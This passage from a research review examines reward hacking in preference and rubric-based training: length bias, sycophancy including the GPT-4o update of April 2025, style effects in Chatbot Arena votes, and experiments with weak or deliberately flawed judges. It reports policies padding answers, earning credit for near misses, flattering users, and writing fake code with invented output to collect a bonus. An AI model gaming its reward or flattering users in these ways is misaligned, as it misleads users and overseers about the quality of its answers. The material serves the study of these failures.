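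| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | General questions | Technical questions | Conversation |
| Source of preferences | Human raters | Upvotes | Generated automatically |
| Average tokens before and after training | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

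On WebGPT, the reward rose by 0.82 in total but by only 0.02 among responses of similar length. Few WebGPT responses from before and after training were similar in length, so Singhal and colleagues repeated the analysis with a drift penalty three times as strong, which kept the lengths closer. The share of the reward gain not due to length was then 15% on WebGPT, 57% on Stack and 19% on RLCD. The Stack figure may be high because that model's answers were already near the length limit before training, which left length little headroom.

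The policies in the last row of the table were rewarded only for approaching a target length, yet they beat the starting model about as often as policies trained on a learned reward model did. The judges were simulated annotators built on OpenAI models. They may have favoured long answers, but that cannot fully explain the result. On WebGPT, the length-only policy averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of the time, while picking the longest of eight responses from the starting model averaged 141 tokens and won only 48%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the drift penalty ruled out repetitive padding, so the policy had to reach the target by writing more descriptive answers.

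The researchers traced most of the preference for length to the reward models. Raters and voters chose the longer response only slightly more often than the shorter one, but the reward models' scores correlated with length at 0.55 to 0.72. On WebGPT, the reward model predicted people's choices 61.5% of the time. After they balanced its training data so that longer responses were no more likely to be preferred, the correlation disappeared. But its accuracy fell to 52.6%, little better than guessing, so it had apparently learned very little about the answers apart from their length.

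Two explanations other than a biased judge remain possible. Readers may want longer answers because these often contain more information. Or the other qualities may have been too hard for a small reward model to learn from 19,600 examples with noisy labels, in which case it relied on length instead. Changes to the reinforcement learning stage, such as a penalty on length, made responses shorter than standard training did, but in every run that worked, the responses were still longer than the starting model's.

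### Misleading language and agreement

More recent studies of preference training look at tone and honesty. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF on four kinds of misleading language: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims, and paltering (misleading someone with literally true statements). After training, more than 80% of responses received the top satisfaction rating of 5, which the paper describes as a 48% increase. All four kinds also became substantially more common on the Marketplace benchmark. On questions testing political neutrality, the increases were smaller: about 10% for weasel words, 6% for empty rhetoric, and 4% each for paltering and unverified claims.

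Satisfaction and misleading language rose together, which is consistent with a judge that rewards how an answer sounds. But the comparison does not show that evaluators liked the misleading phrases themselves. They may have liked more detailed or decisive responses, and the weasel words and unverified claims may have been a side effect. It is also hard to say how much a better judge would have helped without a second model trained on a reward that detects these faults.

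*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a condition under which one such trait spreads. Sycophancy is a tendency to agree with users or flatter them, for instance by accepting a false premise or confirming a mistaken calculation, and the paper notes that it often increases after preference training. The paper proves that sycophancy rises when sycophantic responses are overrepresented among the starting model's high-reward responses. This follows the same logic as the selection formula, so a developer could check for the problem before training by taking the model's responses to questions with false premises and seeing whether the ones with the highest rewards agree with the user more often than the rest.

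The condition does not explain why agreement and reward go together. People may enjoy agreement even when they know the premise is false, or they may fail to notice the mistake. Poor detection of accuracy is the problem only in the second case. In the first, raters report their preferences correctly, and a judge that measured those preferences more reliably would make sycophancy worse.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

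On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. By Sunday the 27th, the company could see that the model was flattering users, validating their doubts and encouraging impulsive actions. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

OpenAI published two explanations. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the behaviour to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the update's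 changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

A made-up example shows how this can happen without a fault in the primary signal. Suppose a flattering response loses 0.3 points on the primary signal and gains 0.5 on user feedback. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, flattery lowers the total reward by 0.14, so training discourages it. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, flattery raises the total by 0.02, so training encourages it. The primary signal still penalizes flattery by 0.3 points, but its weight is now too low to offset the gain from user feedback.

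The company's checks before release missed the problem for different reasons.

- Automated evaluations, including those of behaviour, looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy.
- Safety evaluations concentrated on harm by malicious users, and on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health.
- In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model.
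- Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy.

OpenAI released the update based on the user trial, despite the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision. The trial could not act as a reference judge because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the new reward signal used. A model that had learned to please users even when that meant being less honest would probably do well in it.

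The episode is unusual because the model already had the neglected quality. The previous version gave more balanced answers, and restoring it solved the problem, so balance probably wasn't too difficult to learn. It is much harder to rule out that users wanted the sycophancy, at least in single conversations. OpenAI plans to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, which assumes that people's immediate reactions differ from what they would want on reflection.

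The evidence for the cause is also limited. The update included changes to memory and newer training data as well, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI describes its account as an early assessment and says only that user feedback likely amplified the shift. It reports no comparison run without the new signal, so its account doesn't establish how much the signal contributed.

### Votes and writing style

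Chatbot Arena's votes offer a way to measure how much users reward style across many released models. The site ranks models with the Bradley-Terry formula, treating each vote as a contest between two strengths. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added the style of the two responses to the formula:

probability that model A wins = σ(strength of A − strength of B + effect of style differences).

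The style differences are in length and in the numbers of headings, bold phrases and lists. The researchers divide the difference in length by the combined length, so 520 tokens against 500 gives 0.02, while 40 against 20 gives 0.33. The regression estimates the models' strengths and the effects of style together, so a model's adjusted strength is an estimate of how often it would win against responses written in the same style.

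Two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, fell below most of the leading models in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved into a tie for first place. Length had by far the largest effect of any style feature.

Arena's *Sentiment Control*, a follow-up from 2025, added controls for emoji and emotional tone. A language model classified the tone of each response from very negative to very positive. The paper starts from the observation that recent models on the site seemed more emotionally expressive than earlier ones. Responses with a very positive tone beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. With tone and emoji held constant, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the ranking, and Claude 3.7, which has a plainer style, rose.

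This does not make the votes mistaken, since users may reasonably prefer a friendly, well-organised answer, and some asked for a particular tone. Very negative responses beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because people ask chatbots to insult them for fun. Both analyses are also observational, a limitation acknowledged in both posts. If a response is longer because it explains its reasoning, controlling for length removes some of the effect of its substance as well as its style. A drop in the adjusted ranking therefore doesn't prove that a model is less accurate than its votes suggest.

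The rankings also don't show what training did to any of these models, because the models differ in size, data and developer as well as in style. But they do show what a reward model could learn from such votes. The general reward model in Wen and colleagues' experiments came from the same site, and a policy trained on it could gain reward from length and tone whether or not its answers improved.

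### Verifiable and open-ended tasks

A broader pattern in AI progress also seems to fit the claim about unequal detection. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. They cite their own tests of AI agents on open-ended research, where expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers. If models improve most where developers can check the results, such a gap should appear and widen.

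However, Kapoor and colleagues compare whole tasks, which differ in many ways besides how easy they are to check. Writing a good research paper may be harder than solving a well-specified problem even with a perfect judge, and developers may have trained models less on it. The claim about unequal reliability is about criteria within one reward. A model could lag on open-ended tasks even if training improved every criterion within them at the same rate. It could also do well on verifiable tasks while its explanations became less honest.

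## Rubric training runs measured criterion by criterion

Rubric-based training produces a verdict on every criterion, so researchers can check what a policy received credit for and whether it deserved that credit. Mahmoud and colleagues come closest to testing the claim about unequal reliability directly, with matched runs under a weak judge and a strong one.

The researchers trained the policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with GRPO on either 12,519 medical prompts or 19,806 science prompts. They used each prompt set with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and a strong judge (GPT-OSS-120B), for four runs in total. A panel of three reference judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded responses on the same criteria. Before training, the researchers compared each candidate judge's grades of the policy's responses with the panel's majority vote.

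| Field and judge | Agreement with panel | False positives | False negatives | Estimated J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weak | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% | 0.63 |
| Medicine, strong | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% | 0.82 |
| Science, weak | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% | 0.57 |
| Science, strong | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% | 0.84 |

The error figures are shares of all verdicts, so they cannot be used directly in the formula for J. The last column assumes that the untrained policy met 30% of the criteria, which is close to the score the panel gave it.

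On this estimate, even the weak judge had a J of about 0.6. If its errors had been random, they should have slowed training but not reversed it. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by the middle of the weak-judge run, then fell to 0.36 by step 450, while the score given by the weak judge kept rising. The runs included a small penalty for drifting from the starting model, but that doesn't explain a reversal. More likely, the policy learned to produce responses that the weak judge misjudged.

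Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to credit and calculated the share, by weight, that all three reference judges rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. The share also rose by about 25 points for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters trained on the medical prompts with the weak judge, although the reference judges gave these policies higher scores overall.

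This measure can rise even if the number of wrong awards stays the same, because it is a share of new credits and genuine gains become rarer as training goes on. The fall in the panel's score doesn't have that weakness, and neither does a check on HealthBench, where another model, GPT-4.1, graded the two medical policies against physicians' criteria. The weak-judge policy went from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200 and then down to 0.277. The strong-judge policy reached 0.319 at step 350 and ended at 0.316. (Mahmoud and colleagues put the weak-judge policy's loss at 25% of its gain, but their scores imply 19%.)

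The panel is made of language models, so the researchers compared it with about 3,200 expert verdicts in each field. They used macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for passing and failing criteria. Panel members scored 79.4 to 81.3. The strong training judge scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, and the weak judge scored 76.3 and 74.5. The strong judge agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did, so some of the credits that the panel rejected in the strong-judge runs may have been correct. The evidence against the weak judge is firmer, though the experts graded answers from older models on different rubrics.

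### Credit for near misses

Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 explain the judges' error on each of 53,447 wrongly credited criteria. A smaller model then sorted the explanations into three main types.

In 36.0% of cases, the judge passed a response that met only some parts of the criterion. One criterion required at least three items with an explanation of each, and the judge passed a response that only gave several relevant examples. In 34.6%, the judge treated something unstated as if the response had stated it, such as the reason behind a recommendation. A bicarbonate answer that advised a partial first dose without saying why could therefore earn the 4 points for the explanation. In the remaining 29.4%, the judge accepted a related concept or a mention of the right topic in place of what the criterion required. For example, a general warning about overcorrection might pass as a recommendation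 to give 150 milliequivalents.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of the three types were nearly the same for both judges, in both fields, and throughout training. All three types occur when a response comes close to what the criterion requires, and none of them separates style from accuracy. A policy can learn to write responses that come close without learning the missing fact or reason.

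In one example from *MetaRubric*, a patient asks how often to attend check-ups after receiving a stent, and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The response only says that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met. *MetaRubric* tested this by having GPT-5.5 edit 1,000 responses that had earned credit on a criterion. One edit removed everything needed to meet the criterion, and the other removed only generic statements.

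| Judge | Awards kept without the required content | Awards kept without generic statements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

The gap between the two columns serves as J for these edited responses. It is 0.11 for GPT-4o-mini, far below the 0.6 estimated for the same judge on an untrained policy's medical answers. The test probably exaggerates the problem, because the judge had already approved every response in it, and some may have lacked the required content from the start. But training also favors responses the judge approves, so a J measured before training can greatly overstate the judge's reliability.

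*MetaRubric* also trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench with each of these judges. In both runs the training reward rose while the score from three stronger judges fell. Each configuration used only one random seed, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

### A signal for when to stop

A developer who trains with a weak judge cannot see the reversal in that judge's scores. Mahmoud and colleagues found a substitute measure that needs no outside judge. At each checkpoint, they had the policy write ten responses to each prompt with the rubric in its instructions. They then calculated the probability the policy assigned to those responses with and without the rubric. The difference in average log-probability per token is the "self-internalization gap". It moves toward zero as the policy's responses without the rubric become more like its responses with it.

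Within each run, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97 and came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's peak. The training judge's reward peaked at or near the end of every run. On the medical prompts with the weak judge, stopping at the reward peak would have lowered the panel score by 0.45 to 1.81 percentage points across the three policy sizes, while using the gap to decide when to stop would have lowered it by at most 0.13. The method prevents a fairly small loss. It also produces a single number for the whole rubric, so it cannot show which criteria have stopped improving.

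In the same experiment, the panel scored the untrained model at 0.75 in medicine and 0.65 in science when it could see the rubric, higher than any trained policy scored without the rubric. The model could clearly write answers that met most of the criteria. But these scores do not show that it already had the medical knowledge, because a criterion such as "recommends about 150 milliequivalents" gives away the answer.

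### Completeness rose and correctness fell

Even training with the strong judge produced a policy whose responses read worse overall. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the three reference judges to compare the final medical policy with the starting model. With the rubric, the judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts, but when they then compared the two without it, they preferred the starting model on 78.4%. The judges also rated each response from 1 to 7 on several qualities without the rubric.

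| Quality | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

All three judges agreed that completeness had improved and factual correctness had fallen. These two changes seem to fit the claim that a quality that is easy to check improves while a subtler one deteriorates. But conciseness fell most, and poor detection probably doesn't explain that decline, because a judge can assess conciseness from the text alone.

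The fall in factual correctness depends partly on how the judges measured it. Their instructions tied the ratings to the number of false claims: 7 for none, 5 for one or two, 3 for three or four, and 1 for five or more. A drop of 0.85 corresponds to roughly one more false claim per answer. Meanwhile, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt at different stages of training, those that met more of the rubric contained more false claims (a correlation of 0.18), but the share of claims that were false hardly changed with rubric score (−0.03). The model may therefore be no more likely to get any given fact wrong, although a patient who reads the longer answer is still exposed to more errors.

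### What the rubric paid for

The rubrics' weighting may also explain the lag in correctness. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 of the rubrics. Criteria that reward a response for including something carried 90.2% of the weight. Those that reward it for avoiding something, such as false statements, carried 8.6%, and the rest fitted neither group. The next table shows how often the panel judged that the policy met each kind of criterion before and after training. The last column divides the change by the policy's initial headroom.

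| What the criterion asks for | Weight | Before | After | Headroom gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% | 47% |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% | 36% |
| A list of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% | 25% |
| A specific factual statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% | 16% |
| Good style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% | 12% |
| No false statements | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% | 5% |
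| Avoidance of some other fault | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% | −16% |

The biggest gains came where the policy could satisfy a criterion by adding a sentence. A standard line advising the reader to see a doctor meets many safety criteria at once. Longer answers are also more likely to contain a required fact, and among answers to the same prompt, the score on inclusion criteria correlated with length at 0.53. Each added claim also risks breaking a rule against false statements, but with little weight on that rule, the policy could gain more reward by adding claims than it risked losing through errors.

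In this rubric, "accuracy" covers both specific factual statements and whether the rest of the answer is true. The specific statements, such as that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass during pregnancy, held almost half the weight, and the policy improved on them. They resemble the bicarbonate criterion that names the safe dose. The rubric placed far less weight on the truth of the rest of the answer. Style criteria gained less of their headroom than factual statements did, whereas a simple contrast between visible style and hidden substance would predict the opposite.

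Overall quality fell further under the weak judge than under the strong one. Mahmoud and colleagues report a fall of 2.26 points in the medical run with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong judge (slightly different from the 1.02 in the ratings above). In science, the falls were 1.65 and 0.31. Factual correctness, relevance, conciseness and safety also declined more steeply under the weak judge. Since the rubrics were the same, this suggests that the judge caused the difference, unless it came from chance variation between single runs. The decline that remained under the strong judge is more consistent with the imbalance in the rubric.

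Even there, poor detection might have contributed. The strong judge's 92% agreement is an average over all criteria. Criteria about false statements make up so little of the rubric that guessing on them would have lowered the judge's average by less than two points. Judges can do badly on some criteria while doing well overall. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison of 18 judges on the harder half of a set of disputed criteria, where balanced accuracy ranged from 55.65% to 84.81% (a J of 0.11 to 0.70). Mahmoud and colleagues do not report error rates by type of criterion, so their results don't show how much of the problem came from the rubric and how much from the judge.

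They describe the link between the rubric's balance and the loss of quality as a correlation, and suggest testing it by changing the weights or adding criteria that penalise specific faults. Their computing budget allowed only one random seed per configuration, and they acknowledge that the reference judges may share blind spots with the training judges.

Mahmoud and colleagues' replication on HealthBench prompts supports the pattern but not its explanation. Completeness rose by 0.84, while factual correctness fell by 0.42 and conciseness by 1.38. They consider these smaller changes consistent with HealthBench's criteria being better balanced, since criteria that reward avoiding something carry 22.5% of the weight. But the policy wasn't trained on those criteria, and the judges rated the answers without seeing a rubric. A simpler explanation is that answers to these prompts lengthened less,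 to 1.7 times their original length rather than 2.8 times.

### A second set of medical and science runs

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found a similar reversal with newer policies. They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and tested them on prompts from other datasets, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reference judge. For the 8-billion-parameter medical policy, the reference score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and averaged 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. In science, the reference score dropped from 67.5% to about 46%. Almost all of the training judge's errors favored the policy, and the judge never wrongly failed more than 3.1% of criteria.

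For comparison, the researchers trained policies with a random part of each rubric left out of the reward at every step, which made shortcuts less reliable. The differences at step 600 suggest which criteria full-rubric training had damaged most. With about half of the criteria left out, the 8-billion-parameter science policy met 55.9% of criteria that called for a comparison, versus 41.9% with the full rubric. It met 63.4% of criteria that called for an example, versus 59.5% with the full rubric. In medicine, the advantage was 3.9 points on clinical criteria but only 0.5 on communication criteria.

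Yang and colleagues conclude that criteria demanding substantial content degrade first. Their breakdown is only indirect evidence for this, because it compares different policies at one moment instead of following the same criteria through an ordinary run. The contrast was also weaker in the 4-billion-parameter medical policy, which gained 4.0 points on clinical criteria and 3.2 on communication.

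The researchers describe late answers under the full rubric as templates of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every late science answer reached the length limit. The templates seem to have displaced content, as in the competition for space discussed earlier, but the researchers did not test whether a higher limit would have prevented the damage.

### Uneven progress with exact checks

Criteria can improve at very different speeds even when each is scored without error. In *SAW*, He, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained small models to call software tools, using two rewards computed by a program rather than a fallible judge. The format reward was 1 if the output had the required structure and 0 otherwise. The correctness reward compared the tool names and settings in the output with the right ones, on a scale from −3 to 3. Correctness rose quickly and levelled off around steps 25 to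 30, while format stayed near zero until correctness had mostly stopped improving.

The reward scales explain part of this. Going from the worst to the best result added 6 points for correctness and only 1 for format, so summing the raw rewards heavily favored correctness. However, *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) found slow progress on format in tool use even with a method that standardized each reward separately. After 10 steps, models trained with that method produced the required format in 2% of test cases, compared with 4% for ordinary GRPO and 97% for a third method, which directed each reward's learning signal to the tokens that determined it. Correct format depends on a few tags, but the usual methods spread the credit for them over the whole response. Accuracy could suffer in the same way when the safety of a long answer depends on one number, such as a dose.

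The order can differ between training runs. In *JudgePanel* (2026), which trains a model to simulate a discussion among several judges, format stopped improving after about 50 steps, while correctness and discussion quality were still developing.

He and colleagues also trained a model to summarise Reddit posts, and this experiment fits the claim better. A language model scored each summary from 0 to 10 on quality, meaning accuracy and coverage, and on conciseness. The two scores had equal weights and almost equal starting values, 7.34 for quality and 7.35 for conciseness. Ordinary GRPO raised quality to 8.71 and conciseness to 9.49, which is about half of the available headroom for quality and four fifths for conciseness. Weight and headroom cannot account for this difference. Difficulty still can, since cutting words may be easier than covering a post accurately. And because the training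 judge also did the final scoring, its errors could have distorted the measured gains themselves. (He and colleagues designed their experiments to test a method that shifts weight toward rewards that still vary.)

### The missing comparison

No published study appears to relate each criterion's improvement to the judge's accuracy on that criterion while holding difficulty, headroom and weight constant. *Autorubric* reports pass rates for different kinds of criteria in a small training run, but calls them exploratory. Its check with a second judge was inconclusive because it also used newly generated responses.

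The largest comparison of judges measured only their overall accuracy. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) selected 12 training judges from 52 candidates and used them to train Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial rubrics. They measured each judge's agreement with three leading models, which also scored the trained policies. Very weak judges could harm the policy, but higher agreement did not reliably produce a better one. On the hard HealthBench prompts, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B both had an F1 score of about 0.76 as judges, but training with Gemma produced one of the best policies, while training with Qwen3 8B left the policy worse than before.

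This is evidence against choosing a judge by its average agreement, but not against the claim about individual criteria, because two judges with the same average can make their errors on different criteria. Plesner and colleagues say they did not investigate which errors cause which outcomes. They also did not repeat runs under controlled random seeds, so some differences between policies may be due to chance.

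A suitable test would extend the design of Mahmoud and colleagues. Researchers would group criteria into types, train the same starting policy under several judges, and measure each judge's J for each type. They could then fit

gain on type k under judge j = aₖ + cⱼ + b × Jₖⱼ.

Here aₖ accounts for whatever makes a type of criterion improve quickly or slowly under every judge, including its difficulty, initial headroom and weight. The term cⱼ accounts for the overall speed of training under a particular judge. The additional gain from better detection is b, which is positive if the claim is right.

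Suppose two judges both detect clarity with a J of 0.9, but one detects false statements with a J of 0.2 and the other with a J of 0.8. Clarity improves by 20 points in both runs. If the score for avoiding false statements rises by 5 points under the first judge and 15 under the second, better detection has added 10 points. If it rises by 5 points under both, the difficulty of the task or the design of the rubric is a better explanation for the small gain than the judge's reliability.

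The researchers would need one reference to measure J and a different one, preferably human experts, to measure the gains. If a single panel did both and was too strict about false statements, it would reject some of the training judge's correct verdicts, which would lower the estimated J, and miss some of the policy's real progress on the same criteria. Low J and small gains would then appear together even if one did not cause the other. The researchers would also have to measure J again during training, on the policy's new responses, because of the near misses that *MetaRubric* found. Running several seeds per judge would show how much the gains vary by chance.

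Some of the tools for measuring training by criterion exist. *RAR^2* estimates how consistently a judge applies each criterion. *RARE* (2026) records when the judge first gives all eight responses to a prompt full credit on a criterion, which shows when its scores leave no room for improvement on that criterion. Yazdani and colleagues update their estimates of each criterion's difficulty as the policy changes, but those estimates rely on the training judge's verdicts. If the judge cannot detect whether responses meet a criterion, that criterion may look hard to meet, or the responses may appear not to differ on it.

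Researchers could also add a known flaw to the judge, as *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does with biases. If they lowered J for randomly chosen criteria, the damaged and intact criteria would have the same difficulty and weight on average.

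## Experiments with known flaws in the judge

When training under an ordinary judge goes wrong, researchers have to infer the cause. They seldom know the true quality of each response, real judges have several biases at once, and researchers have no direct sign of when the policy starts to exploit one of them. If they plant a flaw in the judge, they know what it gets wrong and can repeat the training without the flaw. Any difference between the two runs beyond chance variation then comes from the flaw. But a planted flaw may be larger or simpler than a natural one. Researchers can also measure the flaws of an unmodified judge before training and test whether the measurements predict what the policy exploits.

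### Random errors

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) added random errors to the reward for writing short Python programs. The reward was the share of three unit tests that a program passed. In the main experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3 8B with every test result reversed for a random share of the response groups, then evaluated it with the correct results.

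Without planted errors, the model scored 0.890 out of 1. Its score stayed within one percentage point of that with up to 20% of groups reversed. It lost 1.4 points at 25% and 2.0 at 30%, and dropped substantially at 40% and above. These estimates come from three to six runs per setting and 90 test problems. The 95% confidence interval at 20% ranges from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so Plesner and colleagues do not call 20% a safe level.

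Reversing a whole group is also a mild kind of error. The update for that group points in exactly the wrong direction, but at a rate of 20% the correct updates outnumber the reversed ones four to one, and the average update keeps 60% of its size. A rubric judge that errs separately on each criterion is more like a program that flips each test result independently. Flipping 10% of results this way lowered Qwen3 8B's best score from 0.900 to 0.854, while reversing 10% of groups lowered it only to 0.891. J is 0.8 in both cases, so J alone does not determine the cost of random errors. (The score for separate flips comes from only two runs.)

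A long rubric offers some protection against judge errors. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) points out that independent errors average out across criteria, so if each of M equally weighted criteria has error variance τ², the average has error variance τ²/M. But as criteria are added, each one's contribution to the score shrinks faster than the standard error does. With 16 criteria and a standard error of 0.4 on each, the average has a standard error of 0.1, while meeting one more criterion adds only 0.06. Averaging therefore makes the overall score more reliable but doesn't make any one criterion easier to learn.

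Other experiments found less tolerance for wrong labels. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports measurable losses with 20% to 30% wrong labels and no safe threshold. Gupta and Joshi attribute the conflict to the kind of error. The wrong labels in that study were the model's own wrong answers, so training rewarded mistakes the model already tended to make. Tolerance also varies between models. In another experiment they review, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark after researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without flips. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, although J is still 0.4 at that rate and theory predicts only slower learning.

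### Errors that depend on the response

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and systematic errors on the same task. They trained two models to add and subtract decimal numbers, which the models initially did correctly about 20% of the time. A program checked each answer exactly, except for one type of error that the researchers planted in each run. The table gives the percentage of new problems that the trained models solved on one attempt.

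| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Passes a random half of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Fails a random half of correct answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Fails correct answers in a common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Passes wrong answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Passes any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Passes any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

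The models lost at most 14 points when the judge made random errors. They lost almost nothing when it wrongly failed a common format, because they learned to avoid that format. They lost between 16 and 92 points when it wrongly passed near misses or responses containing the word "Certainly". Once nearly every response contained a near miss or "Certainly", nearly all of them earned the reward, and the models had little left to learn from. The order of these outcomes was the same with three random seeds.

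"Python" did more damage than "Certainly" because the models wrote imitation code and made up its output to earn credit for it. They put "Certainly" in front of ordinary, mostly correct arithmetic. Egashira and colleagues measure this with conditional advantage, which is the average advantage of the responses that contain a pattern, calculated from true correctness. It is positive if those responses tend to be better than the others in their group.

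They then trained OLMo3-7B 51 more times, rewarding a different three-word phrase each time. Phrases that were common at the start and had a negative conditional advantage led to collapse. "Reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of the starting model's responses and had a conditional advantage of −0.13. Rewarding it taught the model to repeat its instructions instead of answering, and accuracy fell to 2%. "Let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage, −0.14, but appeared in only 5.9% of responses. The phrase disappeared before the model could exploit it, and accuracy reached 89%.

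The same flaw can therefore ruin one policy and leave another unharmed. An instruction-tuned model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, never wrote "python" during training, so a judge that accepted the word trained it about as well as a perfect judge did. The judge's initial error rate is also a poor predictor of how well the trained model will do. A judge that accepted near misses on only one side of the true value made fewer errors at the start than one that accepted them on both sides, but the models trained with it did worse, apparently because they learned to aim too high or too low.

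### A planted bonus in a rubric judge

Arithmetic has one criterion, while the claim about neglect concerns rewards with several. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* introduces CHERRL, a testbed that plants a bias in a rubric reward. One judge scores the response against the rubric, and a second judge checks for a chosen feature:

reward = rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0).

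The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions from HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks. On each dataset they tested four features separately: particular words or phrases, words of blessing, praise of the response itself, and a rigid layout. They recorded the rubric score throughout so they could see when the reward diverged from it.

This happened in six of the eight settings. In the table, the onset is the step at which the bonus made up a noticeable part of the reward and the feature had become common among high-scoring responses. The odds ratio compares the odds of finding the feature in responses that scored above 0.5 on the rubric with the odds in the rest, over the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. A value below 1 means that the feature was less common in good responses. The last column gives the trained model's score on a separate benchmark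 of the same kind of task. The model trained without a bonus scored 47.4 on the medical benchmark and 33.3 on the instruction benchmark.

| Dataset | Feature | Odds ratio | Onset (step) | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Blessing | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
| Medical | Words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |
| Instructions | Words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
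| Instructions | Layout | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |

The researchers conclude that a policy learns a bias sooner when the feature is associated with good answers. Training for real quality then also makes the feature more common, which gives the policy more chances to receive the bonus. Across the six runs, the rank correlation between odds ratio and onset is −0.83, just short of significance at the usual 5% level.

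Repeat runs weaken this result. They changed the bonus to 0.3 and then to 1.0 for two of the features, the medical words and the instruction layout. The policy exploited the words much sooner than the layout both times (step 133 against 316 at 0.3, and step 70 against 262 at 1.0), although the words had the lower odds ratio. The layout may have come later because the policy had trouble producing it.

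The researchers measured how hard each feature was to produce by asking the untrained model for it directly. The model produced the medical words every time, blessings 99% of the time and self-praise 95%, but the layout only 66%. This matches their other conclusion, that a policy exploits a bias more slowly when the feature is hard to produce. The medical words went from 20% to 60% of responses in 18 steps. The layout needed 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%, and making the bonus larger hardly changed that. Only one of the four features was hard to produce, so the layout's slow spread could have some other cause.

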